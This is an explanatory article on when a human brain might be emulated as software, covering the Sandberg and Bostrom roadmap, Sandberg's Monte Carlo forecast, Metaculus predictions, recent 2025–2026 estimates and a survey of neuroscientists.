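# How soon could a human brain run as software? Forecasts for this century and for a much longer horizon

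## What it means to run a human brain as software

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and causal workings, so that it behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons. The process is informally called mind uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists write roadmaps for it, a few hundred people work towards it, and forecasters estimate when it might happen. Their estimates range from the middle of this century to some time in the next one to never. They differ partly because people disagree about brains and computers, and partly because people use one phrase for several different achievements.

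*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the plan that the field still refers back to, came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It proposes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, building a software model of what the scan shows, and running it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses (spikes) across junctions called synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that nobody has to understand how this activity produces thought. A complete inventory of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough for thinking to emerge when the model runs. They do allow that the builders need some understanding, if only to decide which data matter and to test whether the model works.

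### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces some outward behaviour or activity of a system without copying its inner causes. The contrast with emulation comes from computing. To play a 1980s console game on a modern laptop, a programmer can write a new game that looks the same, which is a simulation. Or the programmer can write an emulation, which reproduces the console's processor and memory step by step, and run the original game on it. The emulation will also run games that the programmer has never seen.

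Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation mathematically. A system's state x changes with its input I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match the original spike for spike for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves as the original might have.

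A chatbot is a convenient example of a simulation of a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

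Writers don't reliably distinguish "simulation" from "emulation". *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience non-profit in Seattle, is about emulation despite its title. It also quotes Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, as saying that language models are brain simulators "in a sense". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not brain simulators, because they process information with a different architecture, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or muscles. The two statements agree about the facts, but a reader who sees "simulation" in a headline about a date can't tell from the word alone what is forecast for that date.

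The definition leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) report in *Biostasis* that researchers disagree even about the hardware. Some think that the parts of the machine would have to interact physically as the parts of a brain do, which might rule out ordinary computers. The forecasts mostly concern behaviour, which is the part anyone could check.

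### The three abilities an emulation needs

Building an emulation requires recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and turning both kinds of data into a working model.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They can insert electrodes, which pick up individual spikes from a modest number of cells. They can also engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope, which covers many more cells but usually blurs the spikes together. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes.

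Present methods can map a person's brain only after death, because they destroy it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, a stage known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A person's emulation could therefore begin only after they had died, and any recordings of their neurons at work would have to exist already. Recordings and a wiring map from the same individual animal make up an aligned dataset, and such datasets are very rare.

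The modelling stage needs both the wiring map, or connectome, and the recordings because the map leaves a lot out. Electron microscopy shows where two neurons touch but little of the chemistry that decides how strongly one affects the other. In the model, each neuron becomes an equation. A simple kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running total of its inputs that drains away over time; when the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. More elaborate kinds divide the cell into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. All of them have adjustable numbers, and by Schons's count even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and researchers fit the numbers to some of the recordings. They then test whether the model predicts the recordings they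 held back. They can also connect the model to a virtual body and compare its movements with the animal's.

A model that passed those tests might still be unable to learn or form memories after the scan. For that it also needs plasticity rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with activity. Schons lists these among the minimum components, along with the wiring, accurate neural activity, and some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. He writes that no existing model of any animal has all of them.

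### From worm to human

Researchers work up to the human brain through smaller ones. The usual starting point is *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the previous animal |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 460 times |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 times |

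The last step, from mouse to human, is the largest as a ratio and by far the largest in the number of neurons added. A mouse brain has less than a thousandth of the neurons in a human one, so a complete mouse emulation would still leave almost all of the scaling to do. Researchers have had the worm's full wiring for decades and have not emulated it, so the obstacle there is something other than size.

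### How much detail is enough

A game console emulator copies the processor and memory but ignores the voltages in individual transistors, because they make no difference to the game. A brain emulation needs a similar cut-off. Its level of detail is how finely it represents the brain, from simple firing units down to single molecules.

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for a brain model. Level 1 contains only abstract information processing, with no neurons. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each cell's membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds proteins. Level 11 goes down to quantum interactions. Finer models need more data and vastly more computing, while coarser ones need more understanding of what the parts do, because their builders have to summarise the missing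 detail correctly.

An emulation is possible only if finer detail stops mattering at some level, a condition physicists call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so people can predict what a program will do without tracking electric currents. In turbulent water, by contrast, small eddies keep altering the large ones, so there is no scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to be like turbulence.

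In an informal poll, their small group of invited workshop guests mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought that something coarser might do, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Nothing since has settled the matter. For the forecasting model in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew the level at random, centred on the electrical detail of level 5. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put a related question to 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the connections between neurons and their strengths, rather than on molecular detail. But a majority also said that recovering a memory from a preserved brain would require reading out the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Only about one in thirteen of the people invited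 took part, so the percentages are rough, but the respondents clearly disagreed.

Researchers at MIT describe the same gap in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for wiring maps, sees no consensus on what a "good enough" model would be. Davy Deng takes the worm's case as proof that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can settle which level of detail is needed, by building models of small animals at different levels and seeing which ones behave correctly. Until then, every date for a human emulation depends on a guess about that level, and a guess one or two levels too coarse can make the date wrong by decades.

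### Three targets, and a fourth goal that is something else

The easiest target is a simulation the size of a human brain with guessed wiring. Computers have already run such simulations. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Its wiring is estimated from MRI scans, its connection strengths are drawn at random, and it cannot learn.

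A generic emulation is built from data on many individuals and reproduces a typical member of a species rather than a particular one. By Sandberg and Bostrom's test, a generic human emulation must show the full range of typical human behaviour and be able to learn as people do.

A personal emulation copies one individual, including their memories and character. Its activity must resemble the original brain's more closely than any other brain's does, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. For a pet, one suggested test is whether people who knew the animal can recognise it. A survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gives some idea of how much harder it is to get the data for a personal emulation. If researchers had a complete structural map of one animal's brain but activity recordings only from other members of its species, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance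 that an emulation with that animal's long-term memories could in theory be made. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62%.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is a separate goal. It doesn't have to work the way a brain does, and today's AI developers aren't copying anybody's brain. As of October 2025, 434 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus, answering the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), put the chance that emulation would reach human-level digital intelligence first at 1%. So a forecast of AGI in the next few years is not a forecast of emulation, though it may affect one if AGI could do the neuroscience that emulation requires.

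### What a date means

Most forecasts are given as a median date, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, so its forecasters saw a 50% chance that there would still be no emulation by then.

Many published dates are also conditional forecasts, which assume something first, for example that emulation is possible at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone will ever emulate a human brain. If it does happen, she gives a 50% chance that it happens by 2080 and an 83% chance by 2150. Her conditional median is 2080. Her overall chance is 30% by 2080 (0.6 × 0.5) and about 50% by 2150 (0.6 × 0.83), so her overall median is seventy years later. If she lowers the 60% to 40%, her overall chance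 never reaches 50% and her overall median becomes "never", while her conditional median stays at 2080.

Sandberg's 2014 model shows this in a real forecast. He generated 100,000 random futures for computing, scanning and neuroscience, and reported a 50% chance of emulation before 2064 "if it ever arrives". In 20% of the runs it never arrived, because computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs, the chance by 2064 is about 40%. When he used an older set of data on the price of computing, the share of failures rose to 51%, but the median date among the successful runs moved earlier, to 2059. This happened because many of the runs that dropped out were ones in which hardware would have delayed emulation. The failure rates are also incomplete, since Sandberg assumed that somebody can eventually turn a scan into a working model. He wrote that he couldn't estimate the chance that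 this assumption is false, and that the inputs were largely his own guesses.

The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey answered a harder question. They gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that a human emulation would exist, and they could answer "Never". The survey defined an emulation as behaving indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied. The median respondent's 50% year was 2125, sixty-one years after Sandberg's 2064. Some of that gap surely reflects disagreement, but the survey's date also accounts for the possibility that emulation never happens, which Sandberg's leaves out.

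The choice of target can just as easily make a forecast date earlier. A personal emulation would also pass the test for a generic one, so a forecaster's date for the generic kind should never be later than their date for the personal kind. The prediction that a computer simulation would have as many neurons as a human brain by 2030 has already come true, although nobody has copied a person's memory.

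## The case for a human emulation before 2100

People who expect a human emulation this century mostly treat it as an engineering project. The human brain is a working example of what they want to build, so they can say fairly exactly what success would look like. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology could reach, whereas nobody in artificial intelligence had a clear way to tell how far off success was. Most of the optimistic forecasts use this clear goal to list the missing pieces and put a date on each one. A clear goal doesn't guarantee fast progress, though, and AI has since advanced far faster than emulation.

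### What is left to build

The biggest requirement that optimists drop is a theory of how brains think. If a list of the brain's parts and the local rules for each part are enough, engineers seem to know already how to start on the remaining work. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that microscopes needed only modestly better resolution, but that automating the scanning and image processing for whole brains would be harder. They called for a research push on inferring how a neuron or synapse behaves from an image of it. They expected neuron models and computers to improve enough without a special effort.

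They also saw no invention that had to come before all the others. Better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, and better software makes the microscopes more useful, so laboratories can make progress in several areas at once. They conceded that slow progress in one area can also slow related areas by reducing demand and funding for their results. In their plan, researchers first use small tissue samples to find out which level of detail works, then automate every step from tissue sample to running model. After that they mostly scale up, from worms and insects through mice and larger mammals to people. One proposed test along the way is to teach an insect or a snail something, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation shows what the animal learned.

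The plan depends on several assumptions besides scale separation. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must not affect behaviour. Researchers must understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them accurately, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the simulation. The emulation must work without most of the body outside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list these assumptions, following Nick Szabo's proposal that designers of untried technologies publish their untested assumptions along with experiments to check them. Trying to emulate small brains is one such experiment, since a careful copy that misbehaves would show that some assumption is wrong.

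The trends behind the forecast vary a good deal in quality. The optimists' best data are on computer hardware, the part of the problem that emulation researchers have least to do with. Computing power has grown fairly smoothly for a long time because consumers and industry pay for faster computers whether or not anybody wants to emulate a brain. Better microscopes depend on research grants and small groups. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs machines that can process a whole brain's worth of tissue, or software that infers a synapse's behaviour from its shape, and Sandberg and Bostrom admit that these specialised tools are the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

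### Turning a computing trend into a date

The roadmap's own dates are only for when computers would be fast enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many things a model must track at each level of detail and how much arithmetic each needs. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into about a million billion small compartments, each needing about a thousand operations ten thousand times a second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom then asked when a million dollars would buy a computer that fast. Processing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

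| Level of detail | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical state of membranes | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7: proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |

A billion-dollar project could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the ordinary one, which at level 5 means 2022 or 2049. Both dates fall before mid-century, when a human emulation should be possible, according to the roadmap, if electrical detail is enough.

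The faster trend pointed to 2022 and now looks far too fast. Schons puts a cluster of 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models, at about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a thousandth of what level 5 requires. That leaves the slower trend, on which a billion-dollar project would reach the required speed in 2049.

Estimates this rough would be useless for most projects, but optimists can still use them because computing power grows exponentially. If Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing requirement ten times too low, the date slips by only about five years. A thousandfold error, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6 of detail, delays it by 11 to 19 years. A forecast of 2049 could slip that far and still fall within this century. This holds only while the growth continues, and only for errors in the computing requirement.

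### A date of 2063, and a disagreement about probes

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They said it requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment for it. Their two biggest uncertainties, ahead of computing, were whether anybody would develop tiny probes that can collect data inside a living brain and whether the people around the technology would cooperate or compete. They drew four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. That conclusion is optimistic, but the most likely of four scenarios can easily have less than an even chance.

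People who think emulation is feasible disagree about whether it needs the probes. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, considered emulation unlikely without them, because neurons process a lot of information within their branches and at their synapses, some 200 uncommon signalling chemicals are involved, and non-neuronal cells also take part. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it shows structure but not activity. MRI can image a living brain but is far too coarse, and electrodes reach too few cells. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed to fill the gap with laboratory experiments on living neurons, refining a model against the results until it was good enough. Eth was very doubtful that this would yield enough detail, partly because neurons in a dish can behave quite differently from neurons in a brain.

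If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, scanning mostly requires scaling up machines that laboratories already own, but if Eth is right, it depends on a device that nobody has built, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Eth has since changed his mind about the prospects, for reasons covered in the case for later dates.

### Sandberg's model, step by step

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg tried to turn its reasoning into probabilities. He used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to show how the results vary. Each run of his model goes as follows.

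1. The computer draws a level of detail, usually within a level or so of level 5. The level fixes the total computing power that the emulation needs, C.
2. It draws a budget for the computer, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold step is equally likely, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It draws a future for computing, M(t), the power that a dollar buys in year t. To do this it picks points at random from historical price data and fits an S-shaped curve to them. Every run therefore gets a slightly different curve, and every curve eventually flattens.
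4. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. If the curve flattens too soon, that year never comes.
5. The computer draws a year within the next 30 in which industrial-scale work on brain scanning begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, give or take ten, by analogy with the effort to sequence the human genome.
6. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model gets its own date, counted from the same starting year but with a much wider spread of 30 years.

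The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a run draws level 5 and a budget of $30 million, about the middle of the model's range. For simplicity, assume that computing follows the roadmap's ordinary-computer trend in a straight line. A million dollars would then buy enough computing power in 2068, and $30 million would buy it nine years earlier, in 2059. If the industrial work begins in 2030, and scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience 25, scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055. The emulation therefore has to wait until 2059 for its computer. The rest of the table changes one draw at a time.

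| Draws | Hardware | Scanning | Neuroscience | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2059 | 2042 | 2055 | 2059 |
| Budget of $1 billion | 2049 | 2042 | 2055 | 2055 |
| Level 6 instead of level 5 | 2078 | 2042 | 2055 | 2078 |
| Neuroscience takes 45 years | 2059 | 2042 | 2075 | 2075 |
| Computing flattens below the requirement | never | 2042 | 2055 | never |

Multiplying the budget by 33 brings the date forward by only four years, because neuroscience then becomes the bottleneck. Delays have no similar limit, because an early date requires all three parts to go well and a bad result in any one is enough to delay the whole project.

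### What the model found

Among the runs that produced emulation, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% of the probability fell before 2040. Hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Those dates leave out the 20% of runs that never succeed. Counting them lowers the chance to 20% by 2053, 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. It passes 50% around the early 2070s, so even the model's unconditional median is several years later than the date people quote.

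The shares of runs limited by hardware, neuroscience and scanning need a similar correction, because they apparently cover only the runs that succeeded. When Sandberg used an older data set, 51% of runs failed for lack of hardware but he classed only 32% as limited by it, which makes sense only if he left out the failures. When the failures are included, computing power delays or prevents emulation in about 65% of runs in the main version and about 67% with the older data. The model's dates therefore depend mostly on its forecast of computer prices.

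Sandberg also considered how much warning people would get, which depends on whether computing power or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. If it is computing power, smaller animals will run as software first and people will have plenty of warning. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough can come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress. Computers would by then be cheap enough to run many copies at once, or one copy very fast. On this account, decades without a working worm emulation would be only weak evidence that a human emulation is far away.

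### Three versions of the same model

Sandberg published two alternatives alongside the main version. One uses the economist William Nordhaus's older price data, with the same kind of S-shaped curve. The other assumes that computing grows exponentially with no ceiling.

| Version | 25%, 50% and 75% of successful runs | Runs that never succeed | Overall chance before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2053, 2064, 2080 | 20% | between 60% and 80% |
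| Older price data | 2047, 2059, 2074 | 51% | between 37% and 49% |
| Exponential growth, no ceiling | 2101, 2115, 2129 | none, in principle | under 25% |

The last column follows from the others. In the main version, for instance, 60% of all runs succeed by 2080 and only 80% ever do, so the figure for 2100 must lie between 60% and 80%.

With a pure exponential, computing has no ceiling, so every run eventually reaches emulation, but the median date moves 51 years later. This is because progress sped up after about 2000. An S-shaped curve can bend upwards to follow the recent fast years and level off later. A pure exponential has a single growth rate, so it has to average the fast years with the many slower decades before them, and it carries that slower average into the future. The roadmap's two trends illustrate the size of the effect. A further ten-billion-fold gain takes 37 years at the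 supercomputer rate and 64 years at the ordinary one.

On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected mainly that an earlier version of Sandberg's model had the cost of computing, relative to the money available for emulation, hit an absolute floor as soon as around 2040. This is a fair objection to the 20% and 51% failure rates, because a richer civilisation could buy more computers. But it doesn't support the early dates, because Sandberg's version without the floor gives the latest dates of all. Fitting an exponential only to the fast recent years could give an early date without a floor, but Sandberg points out that a forecaster who can choose where the fit begins can get nearly any growth rate.

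The alternative data and curves lower the chance of a human emulation by 2100 from better than even to less than one in four. That is a drastic change, although Sandberg writes that they don't change his conclusions drastically. The whole difference comes from how one fits a curve to past computer prices.

### How the 2064 date travels

Other writers often repeat the 2064 figure but tend to leave out its condition, "if it ever arrives". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, omits the condition and credits an approximately 50% probability of emulation by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The figure comes from Sandberg's 2014 model. The roadmap's tables give the earliest years in which computers would suffice, without probabilities. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum also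 omits the condition in *Everything and More* (2022).

Without the condition, a 40% chance becomes a 50% chance. Because of the wrong attribution, a reader who sees 2064 credited to the roadmap in one place and to the model in another may think that two studies agree, when there is only one.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Schons gave the most specific recent dates in January 2026. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. In 2023, he found the idea absurd after reading an estimate that mapping a single mouse brain could take 17 years and billions of dollars of human proofreading. Cheaper ways of tracing neurons changed his mind.

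Schons calls these timelines optimistic. They assume that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, which he thinks could take three to eight years and need about $100 million. He doesn't say how likely that success is, so his late 2040s date for a human emulation can't be turned into an overall probability. His error bars allow ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which stretches the human date to as late as the late 2090s. The dates are for a generic emulation. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals, so Schons doesn't expect the first models to preserve anyone's personality. An emulation of a particular person would come later, if at all.

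One step in Schons's plan is less certain than his dates suggest. He thinks that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for now, so researchers modeling large brains will have to infer what neurons do from their shape, wiring and molecules, which can be measured in dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Sandberg and Bostrom said in 2008 that it needed a research push, and Eth was very doubtful that anyone could do it well enough without probes.

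Schons's late 2040s and Sandberg's 2064 both put a human emulation around the middle of the century, but they may support each other less than the dates suggest, because the forecasts differ on the main obstacle. In Sandberg's model, the usual cause of delay is computing power. Schons says that processing speed is no longer the main problem even in computing, because computers now spend most of their time moving data. His main worry is getting enough biological data to set the models' parameters. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report that Schons led, also names experimental data as the main barrier and says that the capacity to collect it has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

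This matters for the argument that exponential growth limits the effect of mistakes on forecasts. A tenfold error about computing sets the forecast back around five years, while a tenfold error about data, at a fivefold gain per decade, sets it back about 14. Optimists have learned that the bottleneck is data rather than computing, and progress on data is nearly three times slower. More funding could speed up that progress, and with so few people in the field, a large programme might make a real difference. The roadmap warned, however, that extra funding speeds up scanning and computing much more easily than it speeds up understanding.

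The Allen Institute article of May 2026 is vaguer than Schons. It reports that scientists now see a human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. That is more confident than Schons, whose dates depend on a success that hasn't happened yet. The article also gives three to eight years for a full zebrafish or fly emulation. It describes the report that Schons led, and its main scientific source, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored that report, so it doesn't independently confirm his forecast.

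Forecasts on Metaculus are even less precise. In mid-November 2025, the list of related forecasts beside Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) gave a median date of March 2073 for the first human emulation, with a lower quartile of December 2041 and an upper quartile of 2204. Three weeks earlier, the median had been November 2073 with the same 173 forecasters, so the exact month isn't meaningful.

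Optimists tend to quote the median, which supports them up to a point. It implies a chance of between 50% and 75% that somebody emulates a human brain this century, and it is half a century earlier than the neuroscientists' date of 2125. But the middle half of the distribution covers more than 160 years. The forecasters give a 25% chance of an emulation by the end of 2041, whereas Sandberg's model gave 2.4% before 2040. They also give a 25% chance that there will be no emulation until after 2204. Some of them may be counting on advanced AI to do the work. The forecast is also untested. The question stays open until the end of 2100 and may not resolve until 2300, so few of the forecasters can expect to learn how accurate they were.

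### How much of this is guesswork

Sandberg advises readers to take his predictions "with a great deal of salt" and describes the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses. Only the price of computing comes from measurements. The level of detail comes from an informal poll of workshop guests. He chose the range of budgets himself and suggests replacing it with real data on research funding. The starting year is a guess, and the scanning time rests on an analogy with one project in another science. The neuroscience time is a guess with a wide spread, because he saw no way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. He writes that by the time anyone knows which past projects this one resembles, it will be too late for the comparison to help.

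Even the measured input is very uncertain. By 2100, the model's 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys about 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter, so a few per cent of the futures in his model contain computers that seem physically impossible. Hardware is presumably ready early in those futures, which would make the forecast earlier.

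The model also makes early dates look too likely by ignoring the cost of electricity. Most of its emulations use far more energy than a living brain, and some would need more than the world's entire electricity production at the time. Sandberg thought that energy might well hold back emulations in the middle of the century. But he also counts only emulations that run at the speed of a living person, which makes the dates later. A slower one would still be an emulation, and at a thousandth of that speed it would need a thousandth of the computing power, which would be available 19 years earlier on the ordinary-computer trend.

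Sandberg's model also now looks somewhat optimistic. It assumed that industrial-scale work on brain scanning would begin at some point in the 30 years after 2014, on average in 2029. In January 2026 Schons was still describing the work as scattered across academic laboratories and calling for a concerted effort to industrialise it. If industrial-scale work has not yet begun, the average start moves to 2035, and the scanning and neuroscience dates move six years later. The final date moves less, since hardware is usually the last requirement to be met, but each further year without such a programme pushes it later.

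Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objected more generally that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it needs, and that a slow one they overlook could hold up everything else. The roadmap had found no obvious bottlenecks, but Alstott's point was that bottlenecks in a network like this needn't be obvious. In Sandberg's formula, the emulation arrives with the slowest component, so adding a component can delay it but never bring it forward.

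Sandberg's model has no separate date for the probes that Eth considered probably necessary, though one could argue that his broad neuroscience date covers them. Suppose that it doesn't, that an emulation requires the probes, and that there is a 50% chance of having them by 2064, independently of the other requirements. The chance of a human emulation by 2064 then drops from 40% to 20%. A second overlooked requirement with the same independent odds would lower it to 10%. Optimists can reply that some items on their list may turn out to be unnecessary, or much easier than they look, as proofreading now seems to be. That is a reasonable hope, so adding a requirement doesn't necessarily make an emulation this century unlikely. But the date still depends on whether the list is complete, and nobody has yet finished even a worm emulation to check it against.

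## The case for the next century, later, or never

Most people who expect a human brain emulation only after 2100 agree with the optimists that one is possible, but they think more pieces are missing than the optimists do. Many of them doubt that anyone can copy a brain without first understanding how it works. A smaller group thinks no computer will ever emulate a human brain.

### What neuroscientists expect

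The neuroscientists' median date of 2125 comes from a survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran between August and October 2024 and published in 2025. They emailed specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and people with abstracts in the 2022 to 2024 booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The invitation reached 273 engram specialists, of whom 33 (12.1%) replied, and 3,830 people from the COSYNE booklets, of whom 279 (7.3%) replied.

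The researchers asked for dates for a worm and a mouse as well as a human. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures imply roughly a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2100, if the probability rises in a straight line between 2075 and 2125. In Sandberg's main model, the chance was between 60% and 80%.

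The neuroscientists also leave 60 years between simulating a mouse brain and simulating a human one, while Schons leaves little more than a decade. Current trends would give a gap not far from the neuroscientists'. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and if the capacity to collect data keeps growing fivefold per decade, it will take about 44 years to grow that much. Schons's shorter gap requires money to make that capacity grow much faster.

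### What they think a preserved brain contains

Much of the survey was about memory. The researchers asked respondents to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved perfectly by chemical fixation followed by deep cooling. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories.

Few respondents gave answers near that median. The answers had two peaks, one near 75% and one near 10%, and a statistical test supported a division into two camps. Respondents seemed unaware of the split. Their guesses about colleagues' answers closely tracked their own, so people in each camp tended to assume that others agreed with them. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the COSYNE group, with a median of 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

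The estimates for emulation (40% with recordings only from other animals, 62% with recordings from the same one) are hard to reconcile with the 41% for decoding a few memories. An emulation that reproduces all of an animal's long-term memory needs far more information, so it ought to be clearly less likely. But the respondents rated it about as likely, which suggests that many of them gave a general impression instead of working out each case. Some said so in their comments, and one called the answers "wild speculation".

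They also disagreed about which physical details of the brain store memories. Most thought that structures about 500 nanometres across matter, and most thought that the atoms within a molecule don't, but they didn't agree about the scales in between. The candidates include the number of receptors at each synapse, chemical changes that switch genes on and off, the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, and the mesh of molecules around the cells. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where scientists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Memory researchers haven't identified an equivalent unit.

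This disagreement affects the forecast dates because, by the roadmap's figures, computers able to run a model that tracks proteins would arrive 15 to 25 years later than those for a model that tracks only the electrical state of membranes. The protein model would also require a new way to measure proteins across a whole brain.

### How much weight 2125 can bear

The year 2125 is approximate because respondents had to choose from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The researchers told them to pick the year closest to their own estimate, so 2125 stands for anything from about 2110 to 2137. Across that range, the chance of a human emulation by 2100 varies from about a quarter to two fifths. Someone who expected 2300 had to choose between 2200 and "Never".

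The date is also based on fewer than 312 people's answers. The emulation questions came in the fifth of six parts, and only 230 people finished the survey, 25 of them memory specialists. About nine in ten of the original respondents came through COSYNE, so the result mostly reflects one community that favors computational models. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues would like the survey repeated at broader conferences.

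More than nine in ten people who were emailed an invitation never answered. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so respondents can't have joined because they felt strongly about emulation, which would have been the most obvious source of bias. But people willing to spend 20 minutes on questions about memory for a gift card may still differ from their colleagues, and nobody knows in which direction.

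The survey's organisers have an interest in its subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which is concerned with preserving people after death, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death. If their framing affected the answers, it presumably made respondents more hopeful, since the section just before the one on emulation asked them to imagine perfect preservation. The survey's date of 2125 is therefore hard to attribute to scepticism among its organisers.

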